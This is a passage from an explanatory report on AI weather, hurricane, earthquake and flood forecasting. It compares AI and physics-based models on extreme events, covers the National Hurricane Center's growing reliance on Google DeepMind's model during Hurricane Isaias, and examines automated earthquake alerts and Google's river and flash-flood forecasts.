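Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) adjusted forecasts more thoroughly in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They turned each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using what had happened after similar forecasts at the same place. If temperatures averaged 36°C after a model predicted 34°C, they treated a forecast of 34°C as a sign of about 36°C. They then applied a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast above an extreme threshold and includes days without an extreme. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most useful information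 in most cases, including at record levels. But the researchers fitted the adjustment to the same year they tested, so the result measures the information in the forecasts, which may be more than a forecaster could have extracted at the time. Their grid was also about six times as coarse as that of Zhang and colleagues, and a coarser grid smooths out local extremes.

The most useful reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), tests ensembles, which forecasters can use directly. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared Google's two models with the IFS ensemble for heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also included IFS forecasts with a simple statistical correction, because weather services rarely publish raw model output. The middle column below uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and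 the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not.

| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Better Brier score than the raw IFS, three days ahead | Records that occurred for each one forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

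The raw IFS gave no warning of about two in five heat records. The correction eliminated most of these misses but produced too many false alarms, while the AI ensembles predicted roughly the right number of records.

What counts as a record depends on the dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The figures in the table use the operational data, on which Google's models had extra training. Results against ERA5 were mixed, and the IFS gave better probabilities for records at midnight Universal Time. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. There the AI ensembles completely missed 50–52% of records and the IFS missed 62–63%. This lead is smaller, but it depends less on either dataset.

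For heat, the ensemble study is better evidence of what a modern weather service should trust, and the earlier study is a good reason not to treat a single AI map as the worst case. Cold and wind are less settled, because Wessel and colleagues tested only hot extremes, and only for one year. Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to struggle with unprecedented weather too, since the ensembles learn from the same past weather as single-forecast models. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing AI ensembles.

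### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Record weather for one place and month is often ordinary somewhere else, so a model may have seen something similar in training. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when it hasn't. The researchers trained one set of versions of the AI model FourCastNet on data that excluded every period with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 to 5, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms.

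The models failed on all of the storms. A storm is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower, and the real storms fell below 970 hectopascals. The forecasts barely went below 980, close to the lowest tropical pressure left in the training data, 988. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than that, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the model forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated an error.

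Models that had lost the same amount of data at random did fairly well, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause. More worryingly for a weather service, the impaired models predicted global weather and even storm tracks about as well as the others, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

Models trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than models trained without strong storms from any ocean. Apparently, what they learned from storms in the Atlantic also applied in the Pacific, and vice versa. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because those storms get their energy from a different process.

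In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the maximum of 33 mm in the models' training data for that area. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi predicted less than 33 mm. Similar storms had brought as much rain to other parts of the northern hemisphere, and the researchers think the models learned from those. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS without the similar storms would have been a stronger test but was too expensive.

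A city can therefore get a good AI warning of a flood worse than any in its history if something comparable has happened elsewhere. We have much less reason to trust the same model with a storm stronger than any seen anywhere. Researchers have tried deliberately removing storms from the training data of only one, fairly old model, so newer ensembles might do better.

### Weak hurricane winds and ECMWF's correction

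AI weather models forecast a hurricane's path better than its strength. Large-scale winds steer the storm, and a coarse model can represent them well. But the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the centre, which may be barely wider than the spacing between AIFS grid points. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the IFS ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but the peak winds it forecast were too weak. NOAA acknowledges the same weakness in AIGFS.

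AIFS underestimated wind speeds especially badly. Its forecasts for storms from 2025 were too low by an average of almost 29 knots, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026). An error that large would make a Category 4 hurricane with winds of 115 knots appear in the forecast as a Category 2. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) calls the intensity forecasts "absolutely atrocious" because a simple average of past storms would have done better.

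In August 2026 ECMWF presented a correction, developed with the University of Cambridge, that leaves AIFS unchanged. A second program takes a storm's predicted track and strength, along with the wind, temperature and humidity around it, and estimates the error in the AIFS forecast. If AIFS predicts 70 knots and the program estimates that this is 25 knots too low, the corrected forecast is 95 knots. The program combines decision trees with a neural network that processes maps centred on the storm. It was trained on storms from 2016 to 2024, with extra weight on those that strengthened quickly.

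| Wind forecasts for 2025 storms | AIFS | AIFS with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | Almost −29 knots | About −2 knots |
| Error during rapid strengthening | About 70 knots | About 23 knots |

Large errors in both directions can average out to a bias near zero, and the typical error after correction was still around 11 knots. That is about as good as Google's specialised cyclone model. The error was also similar to that of the official American forecasts in the two ocean regions where ECMWF could compare them. Storms that strengthen rapidly, by at least 30 knots in a day, remain the hardest to forecast, and every system still underestimated the strength of some of them.

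The correction's success suggests that the AIFS forecast already contained much of the information about a storm's strength, even though its grid was too coarse to show the strongest winds. Google's cyclone model, which was also trained on a database of past storms, supports this because it predicts intensity well from even coarser input. But as of August, ECMWF's correction was a prototype built for the single AIFS forecast. Lowry advised readers to remain wary when the AI ensemble forecasts weak winds for the rest of the 2026 season.

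### Combining physics and AI

Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side, as weather services do. ECMWF (2025) considers the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for the links between air, ocean and land, and is exploring hybrids of the two. Other proposals include training AI models on simulated disasters that have never happened, and replacing only parts of a physics-based model with learned ones.

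NOAA's HGEFS, the simplest kind of hybrid, combines the 31 forecasts of the physics-based ensemble and the 31 from AIGEFS into one set of 62. Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms either ensemble alone for all the major atmospheric quantities they checked, including temperature and wind near the ground. Models built so differently are less likely to make the same mistake, so their errors partly cancel out.

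Pooling works less well when one half of the ensemble has a consistent bias. Suppose the AI forecasts are always too weak to show a hurricane reaching Category 4. Even if all 31 physics-based forecasts show it, the combined ensemble gives only a 50% chance of Category 4. This may be why HGEFS improves on the physics-based ensemble for hurricane tracks but does worse for intensity. Correcting the AI forecasts before pooling, as ECMWF has begun to do, would keep the better tracks without underestimating the storm's intensity.

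## How hurricane forecasters use AI models

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use AI models only as guidance, but they now rely on that guidance heavily. When Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf coast in October 2026 and the models predicted different landfall locations, the Center favored an AI model from Google DeepMind over the main physics-based models.

### From many models to one forecast

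Every six hours, a forecaster at the Center predicts a storm's position and strongest winds for eight points in time, from 12 hours to five days ahead. The models rarely agree, so forecasters rely heavily on consensus aids, programs that combine the forecasts of several models. The simplest one for predicting a storm's track, TVCN, averages whichever of its member models are available. The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA) gives more weight to models with a better record and tries to correct their usual errors.

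Suppose three models predict landfall 0, 40 and 80 miles east of a port. Their plain average is 40 miles. If the first model usually puts storms 30 miles too far west, a corrected average treats its forecast as 30 miles. If the third model also has the best record and counts double, the average becomes (30 + 40 + 80 + 80) / 4, or 57.5 miles.

The forecaster starts from model guidance and the previous official forecast, then decides how far to change that forecast. For one tropical depression heading towards the mouth of the Mississippi, the National Hurricane Center shifted its forecast track north because the models had shifted, and blended TVCN, a consensus of several models, with Google's model.

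The public mostly sees the forecast as a cone on a map. The Center draws a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain two-thirds of its errors from the past five years, and joins the circles. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles (109 miles) at three days and 200 nautical miles (230 miles) at five. Because the circle sizes come from past errors, the cone doesn't widen when the models disagree.

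### When AI models joined the process

The Center first used AI-based models in live operations during the 2025 season, according to *Forecast Verification Report*, its review of that season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Many of the models were still under development, and output from some did not reliably arrive in time for forecasters to use it.

Wallace Hogsett, then the National Hurricane Center's science operations officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the Center and its partners tested the AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began to consult them alongside their other tools as they gained experience during the season. Google DeepMind developed its hurricane model in partnership with the Center, which also evaluated the AI models from NOAA and ECMWF.

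By June 2026, the National Hurricane Center had made Google's model one of six members of TVCN, an average of track forecasts, and one of eight in the equivalent average for intensity. Its list of HCCA's members still contained no AI weather model. Because TVCN includes Google's model, the model can influence an official track both directly and through the average. If a forecaster gives equal weight to Google's model and a TVCN average with all six members, Google's model supplies 1/2 + 1/12, or about 58%, of the result.

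AI models could also improve the Center's estimates of the odds. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* reports that Google's model offered up to 1,000 forecasts per storm in 2026, compared with 50 the year before. For the family in the earlier example, leaving is worthwhile once the chance of a direct hit exceeds 2.5%. If the chance is 2.5% and the model represents the odds perfectly, there is still a 28% chance that none of 50 forecasts will show a hit. With 1,000 forecasts, about 25 will show one. Google and NOAA are experimenting with using the larger set in the Center's wind probabilities.

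### Results for 2025

The Center measures track error as the distance between the predicted position and the position in its final reconstruction of the storm's path. These are the average errors for 2025, in nautical miles. Within each ocean, every row covers the same set of forecasts:

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
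| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| HCCA | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| Simple average (TVCN) | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| Global Forecast System | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| HCCA | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
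| Simple average (TVCN) | 26.8 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 91.4 | 128.3 |

In the Atlantic, the track errors of Google's model were 15% to 18% lower than those of the official forecast from one to three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its lead there as slight. In the eastern Pacific, its errors were 27% lower at four days and 22% lower at five. So the Center's general claim that its official forecasts beat every individual model on average was not true for track in 2025.

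Google's model and the official forecast were much closer in accuracy on intensity. In the Atlantic, Google's model had smaller errors at three of the eight forecast lengths, by less than a knot each time, and tied at one. Local 10 reported that the model was more accurate at most lengths, but the Center's final figures do not support that. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every length, by 0.7 to 2.7 knots.

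The samples are small. The five-day figures are based on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many of these are successive forecasts of the same storm, so their errors tend to be similar. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because Google's model was unavailable for them.

To allow for easy and difficult seasons, the Center also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

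Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track uses only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved. Across all Atlantic storms in 2025, its two-day error averaged 190.6 nautical miles, compared with 53.4 for the official forecast, which gives the official forecast a skill of 72%. For intensity, the official errors in the Atlantic were up to 50% larger than in the previous five years, but the baseline's errors were up to 90% larger. The storms were harder to forecast, and the forecasters' skill stayed close to its record.

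An average distance can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a storm moves at 12 knots. A forecast that puts it 60 nautical miles behind its real position gets the same score as one that puts it 60 nautical miles to the side, but the first predicts the right town with an arrival time five hours too late, while the second may predict the wrong town. During Hurricane Erin in August 2025, Google's model had the lowest average error but missed the timing of the storm's turn out to sea, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025).

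Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, was a clearer success. Weak steering winds made its path hard to predict, yet the official forecast four days before landfall was only 11 nautical miles off, according to slides from NOAA. Over the whole storm, Google's model did as well as the official forecast or slightly better. Google DeepMind (2026) credits its model with helping the Center warn Jamaica early. Hogsett also singled out Melissa, but cautioned against judging a tool by one storm and said traditional models had done better on others.

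### Preliminary results for 2026

Google's model seems to have extended its lead in 2026. Lowry reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. In these figures, the model's five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

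If HCCA still combines the same models as it did in June, its success means the best intensity forecasts came from physics-based and statistical models with their biases corrected. An AI model gave the best track forecasts but had not made the older models redundant.

In mid-October, Google's model was still predicting storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). All of these figures are preliminary because the Center reconstructs each storm's path before it calculates final errors. It published its 2025 report in March 2026.

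### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on the evening of 9 October 2026. The models had disagreed about its place, time and strength:

| | Landfall | Timing | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models | Near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi | At least 24 hours too late | Weaker |
| AI models | Coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle | Google's within a few hours, three days ahead | Stronger |
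| What happened | Near Destin, Florida | About 8:30 p.m. local time, 9 October | Category 2, winds of 105 mph |

The assessment of the models is also preliminary, and it comes from HurriLab, a weather technology company. Lowry reports that the track errors of the American and European physics-based ensembles were more than double the five-year average. Google's model came closest to the actual landfall point, and the AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also did much better than their physics-based counterparts. Hogsett founded HurriLab in June 2026 after leading the Center's adoption of AI models, so he has a stake in the models' success. But the landfall is easy to check, and physics-based forecasts of a storm near Louisiana were plainly wrong.

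The Center moved towards the AI models in stages. On the morning of 7 October it shifted its track east, though not as far east as Google's model or HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). It also issued watches, which tell people that dangerous conditions are possible, because the more easterly forecasts showed a stronger and faster storm. By that night it was issuing warnings. Early on 8 October, the forecaster noted in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) that the physics-based models were still further west than the AI models. The Center continued to rely on Google's model and HCCA for its official track, and the forecaster called them its best track guidance of the year.

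The forecaster relied on more evidence than a single AI model's forecast. If HCCA still contained no AI weather model, then correcting and reweighting older models had also moved its forecast east.

Local officials acted before the models agreed. Okaloosa County, which includes Destin, declared an emergency at 5 p.m. on 7 October, when the hurricane watch stretched from Mississippi to Indian Pass in Florida. The county ordered people out of its two most exposed zones and prepared for a direct hit from a Category 2 storm, according to the Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026), though its public safety director expected Isaias to weaken to Category 1 before landfall. The extra margin was useful because the storm reached Category 3 on the morning of 9 October and was still Category 2 at landfall.

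Alabama's governor ordered tourists and other non-residents to leave Gulf Shores, Orange Beach and Dauphin Island on 8 October. ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) reports that evacuation orders also covered parts of seven Florida counties by the next day. The Alabama resorts are west of where the storm made landfall, so some visitors left places that its centre missed. It was still reasonable for the orders to cover the possible landfalls, because the models had been so far apart a day earlier.

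An official forecast that followed the physics-based models could have done much more harm. If the Center had forecast that Isaias would arrive 24 hours later than it did, a warning meant to give 36 hours' notice would have given people only 12, even if it had covered the right stretch of coast.

### Why forecasters accept some error for steadiness

A forecaster who always copied the most accurate model would sometimes move the predicted landfall back and forth every six hours. A county cannot plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes so often, because once it has closed schools, opened shelters and put thousands of people on the road, it cannot undo all of that when the next model run is different.

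Hurricane Lowell brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September 2026. Its track shifted well to the east in the three days before its closest approach, which suddenly put those islands at risk of a direct hit. Lowry reports that Google's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but that its early predictions shifted far more.

An invented storm shows the trade-off. It will land 60 miles east of a port, and a county there orders an evacuation whenever the predicted landfall is within 25 miles of it. The model's forecast jumps before it settles. The steadier forecast moves halfway from its previous position to the model's latest one:

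| Hours since first forecast | Model, miles east of port | Steadier forecast, miles east of port |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 |
| 12 | 0 | 15 |
| 18 | 60 | 38 |
| 24 | 60 | 49 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 |

The model is more accurate than the steadier forecast, with an average error of 20 miles against 29. But a county that followed the model would order an evacuation after six hours, cancel it after 12 and order it again after 18. If it followed the steadier forecast, it would give one order, after 18 hours. That is 12 hours after the model's first warning, which could be a serious delay if the roads are slow. But if that first warning had been a false alarm, the steadier forecast would have spared the county a needless evacuation.

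The Center's forecasters use judgement where this example uses a fixed rule. They want to know whether a shift in the models is a real trend before they move the official track very far, and they accept some loss of accuracy in return for a steadier forecast. Until recently, that loss was hard to see. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead from 2023 to 2025 were more accurate and steadier than HCCA and the main global models. They were about as accurate as the simple average, and steadier. Google's model has made the loss easier to see.

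### Whether human adjustment still adds value

There is a good argument that forecasters now change AI models' track forecasts too much. In 2025 they could consult Google's model, yet their errors were larger than the model's at most forecast lengths. Copying it would have reduced their average error. The model was new that year and nobody could know it would do so well, but that excuse is much weaker for 2026, when the gap between their five-day errors and the model's reached 30%.

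Human adjustment may not have improved average accuracy much before AI either. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skillful as the best consensus aids, which are computer programs. In 2025 the official forecast beat one of these aids, HCCA, by 7% at three days, but the forecasters could use Google's model and HCCA probably could not. The lead may therefore have come more from the new model than from the forecasters' adjustments.

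The case for human forecasters is stronger on intensity. Their 2025 intensity forecasts were as accurate as Google's model in the Atlantic and more accurate in the eastern Pacific. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the Center's blended forecast also predicted Isaias's strength better than Google's model did. Forecasters also detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models in the Center's 2023–2025 comparison, but that is weak evidence about Google's model, which was available for only part of the last of those seasons. In 2025, the Google model's ensemble was the best tool for predicting rapid strengthening two or three days ahead, but it did poorly at shorter range.

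Forecasters can also react to new observations without waiting for another model run. Soon after one of the Center's regular updates on Isaias, an instrument dropped from an aircraft measured stronger winds than expected, and the Center upgraded the storm to a hurricane before the next scheduled forecast.

Brennan thinks much of what people contribute is continuity, along with turning a forecast of track and wind into a description of the dangers on the ground. A program could probably provide some of the continuity. The halfway rule in the example above needs no human judgement, and the Center could test a similar rule on Google's forecasts from past storms. If the result were as steady as the official track and more accurate, forecasters would have little reason to make routine track adjustments by hand. People would still have to provide warnings and explanations and decide when to break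 the rule.

Hogsett gave a "resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace hurricane forecasters, saying that somebody has to understand each tool's weaknesses. This is difficult with models whose reasoning even experts cannot follow. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that it was uncomfortable not to know why an AI model gets the right answer. But even without fully understanding a model, a forecaster can notice when it shows a storm weakening while an aircraft measures rising winds. In the FourCastNet experiment, a model predicted ordinary weather well but failed on every Category 5 storm. This suggests that such a check could matter a great deal on rare occasions, though two seasons of average errors cannot show how often those occasions arise.

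## Alerts and payments issued without human approval

Hurricane forecasters have hours to question a model's forecast, but earthquake alerts must go out within seconds, and some disaster insurance pays automatically under a set formula. For these alerts and payments, people make the important decision beforehand, when they choose the rule.

### When a small chance is worth acting on

The family in the earlier example should leave home once the chance of a direct hit exceeds 2.5%. The same reasoning works for any protective action. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting prevents and p the probability of the disaster. Acting costs C every time, while doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

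p > C / L

A warning system can be well worth having even if most of its alerts are false alarms. Suppose a city can spend €1 million on precautions that would prevent a loss of €20 million. The threshold for acting is a 5% chance of disaster, which is the cost divided by the loss. If the city acts 20 times at exactly that chance, an average of 19 alerts will be false alarms, and it will break even by spending €20 million to prevent one loss of €20 million. If the chance is 10% each time, an average of 18 alerts will still be false alarms, but the city will prevent €40 million in losses for the same €20 million.

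The rule assumes that people respond to the twentieth alert as they did to the first. If half the residents now ignore the alerts, and the precautions still cost €1 million, the city prevents only €10 million of losses and the threshold doubles to 10%. The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If disasters that a model rates at 5% actually happen 1% of the time, the city spends €100 million for every €20 million it saves.

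A program can easily compare p with C/L by itself. People still choose C and L, which is harder because L may include deaths.

### Earthquake alerts

Earthquake early warning does not predict earthquakes. It detects one that has already begun and sends an alert that travels faster than the shaking. How much time this gives depends on distance. The table assumes that the damaging waves travel at 3.5 km a second and that the system needs five seconds to detect the earthquake and reach people's phones:

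| Distance from the earthquake | Damaging waves arrive after | Warning | Warning if a person first spends 20 seconds checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 km | 6 seconds | 1 second | None |
| 70 km | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | None |
| 140 km | 40 seconds | 35 seconds | 15 seconds |

If a human had to check each earthquake alert, everyone within nearly 90 km of the earthquake, where the shaking is usually worst, would get no warning. A false alarm means only that most people spend a few seconds under a table. The cost-loss ratio (C/L) is tiny, so it makes sense to send alerts on fairly weak evidence.

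Much of the work is ordinary calculation. A program can work out where an earthquake began from when several sensors detected the first waves, and estimate its magnitude from the strength of those waves. Machine learning is most useful for telling an earthquake from a passing lorry or a dropped phone, though hand-written rules can do this too.

Google's Android system detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in ordinary phones, which makes it useful in countries without a network of seismic stations. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, report that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. According to the summary *Science* printed with the paper, it increased access to earthquake warnings tenfold, to 2.5 billion people. Among users who gave feedback,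 85% had felt shaking, but only 36% had received the alert before the shaking began, while 28% received it during the shaking and 23% afterwards.

In its worst known failure, the system underestimated both of the powerful earthquakes that struck Turkey in February 2023, as Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) notes, even though it measured some 11,000 earthquakes about as well as standard instruments did. Most earthquakes are small, so good average accuracy is weak evidence that the system can measure the rare, very large ones. A very large earthquake also takes tens of seconds to unfold, and its first moments can resemble those of a smaller one. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so a program that underestimates by one step will warn too small an area, and perhaps with too little urgency.

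The system performed much better in Turkey's magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2025. It detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, according to Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*. They put the system's precision, the share of alerts that were correct, at 99%. The median warning came 56 seconds before weak shaking. With shaking spreading at 3.5 km a second, that corresponds to people roughly 200 km away, who needed the warning least. The earthquake was also far smaller than those of 2023, so it did not test whether the system can now handle the largest ones. Google's staff took part in both studies, and Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts* describes the system as a supplement to official warnings.

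### The false alert in Nevada

ShakeAlert, the official American system, covers California, Oregon and Washington. It has nearly 1,700 stations in those states and also uses data from neighbouring states, according to a news report posted by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. People received it through the government's emergency messages, an earthquake app and their phones' operating systems.

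ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 km apart, before it sends an alert, as a scientist explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. In the false alert for that magnitude 5.9 earthquake, five stations supplied bad data. USGS (2026) traced three of the false readings to faulty communications between Reno and its data centres, a fourth to a broken seismometer and a fifth to local noise in a city. Software safeguards against such signals failed to stop the alert.

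The shared communications fault helps explain how a four-sensor rule could fail. Suppose each station has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a false reading at any moment. If the faults are independent, the chance that four given stations all give false readings at once is one in a trillion. But if a single broken link can produce three false readings, that fault and one more false reading are enough to make the rule fail. If the link also has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of both is one in a million. Adding stations that rely on the same link would do little to help, just as adding traders that rely on the same model does little to diversify a market.

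ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that this was the system's first completely false alert, although it had previously warned too many people about real earthquakes. Staff are on watch around the clock, but they examined the data only after the alert had gone out, and then cancelled it. A cancellation can reassure people, but it comes too late for a driver who has already braked or a surgeon who has already stopped work. USGS is changing how the software handles false triggers while keeping the alerts fast. Even so, one completely false alert is a small drawback if the system gives useful warning of a major earthquake.

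### Google's river forecasts

River floods usually develop over days, so a person has time to check a forecast. But conventional flood models need years of local measurements to work well, and only a few per cent of the world's river basins have gauges. Poorer countries tend to have the fewest records.

Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, trained one model on 5,680 gauges around the world so that it could make predictions for rivers without gauges. The model is a recurrent network, which reads weather data one day at a time and keeps a running memory, so it can account for soaked soil or unmelted snow. It uses a year of past weather, a seven-day weather forecast and facts about the terrain to estimate the probabilities of different flows for each day. The researchers tested it on gauges and years not used in training.

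Google compared its flood forecasts with those of the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Commission's physics-based system. For floods expected once every one, two or five years on average, Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. GloFAS had an advantage in the test because its developers had tuned it on some of the same gauges and years.

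Google's flood forecasts were better than GloFAS's but still not good. For five-year floods, their average same-day F1 score, the measure used earlier for price forecasts, ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. If the rates of false warnings and missed floods are equal, a score of 0.21 means that about four in five warnings are false and about four in five floods come without a warning.

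Google replaced that model in November 2024. In Cohen (2024), *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, the company reported that its seven-day forecasts were as accurate as the old model's five-day forecasts. The new model was trained on data from nearly 16,000 gauges and used forecasts from Google DeepMind's weather model. By March 2026 Google's river forecasts covered over 2 billion people in 150 countries, up from 700 million in 100 countries at the new model's launch.

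It is easier to forecast floods in more places than to prove the forecasts are accurate. Google checks its model's predictions for rivers without gauges against floods visible in satellite radar images. The satellite passes only once every 12 days, so it can miss a flood entirely. Google also accepts a location as validated if a similar river nearby has passed, which increased the number of validated locations by 30%. This is a reasonable way to choose where to publish forecasts, but it is weaker evidence than years of measurements from the river itself.

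### Independent tests and rare floods

Google released past forecasts from its earlier model, the one trained on 5,680 gauges, so that other researchers could test it. They often score forecasts by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) reported a median of 0.62 for Google's model and 0.52 for a flood model from ECMWF at 1,218 gauges. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of 1,033 gauges and reported 0.56 for Google's model and 0.59 for its own, a difference small enough to be chance. Almost three-quarters of those 1,033 gauges were in North America, where people are most likely to have other warnings besides forecasts.

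These scores mostly reflect ordinary days. Taccari and colleagues also counted floods, requiring their ECMWF model to predict them on exactly the right day. The results below use forecasts made with weather predictions only one day ahead:

| Flood expected on average once every | Floods detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 50% | 58% |
| 5 years | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 25% | 71% |

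The model detected no floods of a size expected once every 20 years or less often. Taccari and colleagues write in their conclusion that it caught about a third of 50-year floods, but their detailed results contradict this.

They prefer to judge the model's predicted floods on the model's own scale, because it tends to underestimate peaks. Counted this way, false alarms drop to about 15% for the smaller floods and to zero for ten-year floods. But the model raised no alarms for ten-year floods, so it also detected none of them.

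If 63% of alarms for a five-year flood are false, a real flood follows 37% of them. Under the cost–loss rule, an alarm then justifies any precaution that costs less than 37% of what it would save, which could easily include moving livestock or sandbagging a clinic. The two-thirds of floods that arrive with no alarm are a bigger problem, because nobody is warned to take precautions.

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) are much more critical of Google's system in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* They put its rates of false alarms and missed floods above 90% and warn that it could mislead people who rely on it to decide whether to evacuate. Those rates would imply an F1 score below 0.1, well under the continental averages that Nearing and colleagues found. Different rivers, flood sizes and timing rules could explain part of the gap. The criticism is still a good reason for a government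 to test the forecasts on its own rivers before relying on them.

It is also uncertain whether AI has an advantage for the rarest floods. In Ozer and colleagues' comparison, GloFAS scored highest for 20-year floods, although its figures came from a reconstruction of past flows, not real forecasts. The data also included only 92 flood days of that size, compared with 6,718 for floods expected every 18 months.

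### Flash floods

Flash floods develop within about six hours of heavy rain, often far from any river gauge. They cause around 85% of flood deaths, according to World Meteorological Organization figures cited in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026). Google had no measurements to train a model on, so it used its language model Gemini to extract 2.6 million records of the dates and places of past floods from news reports. A smaller recurrent network trained on these records now estimates the chance of a flash flood in the next 24 hours. As in trading, the language model is used only in advance, not in the urgent decision.

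Each forecast covers a 20 by 20 km square, which is coarse because a flash flood may fill one underpass and leave the next street dry. The model covers only densely populated areas, because news reports are scarce elsewhere, and it can't predict floods from a failed dam or levee, according to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*

Zlydenko and Cohen compare Google's model with the US National Weather Service. By their measure, the Weather Service's flash flood warnings caught 22% of major floods, and 44% of the warnings were followed by a flood. They say Google's model does about as well in many of the countries that flood most often. That could help a city with no warning system, but the comparison puts the Weather Service at a disadvantage, because its forecasters warn about small areas at short notice and Google converted those warnings to its own large squares and 24-hour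 periods. The share of warnings followed by a flood is probably too low for both systems, because newspapers miss some floods and a correct warning then counts as a false alarm.

### Who decides whether to warn about a flood

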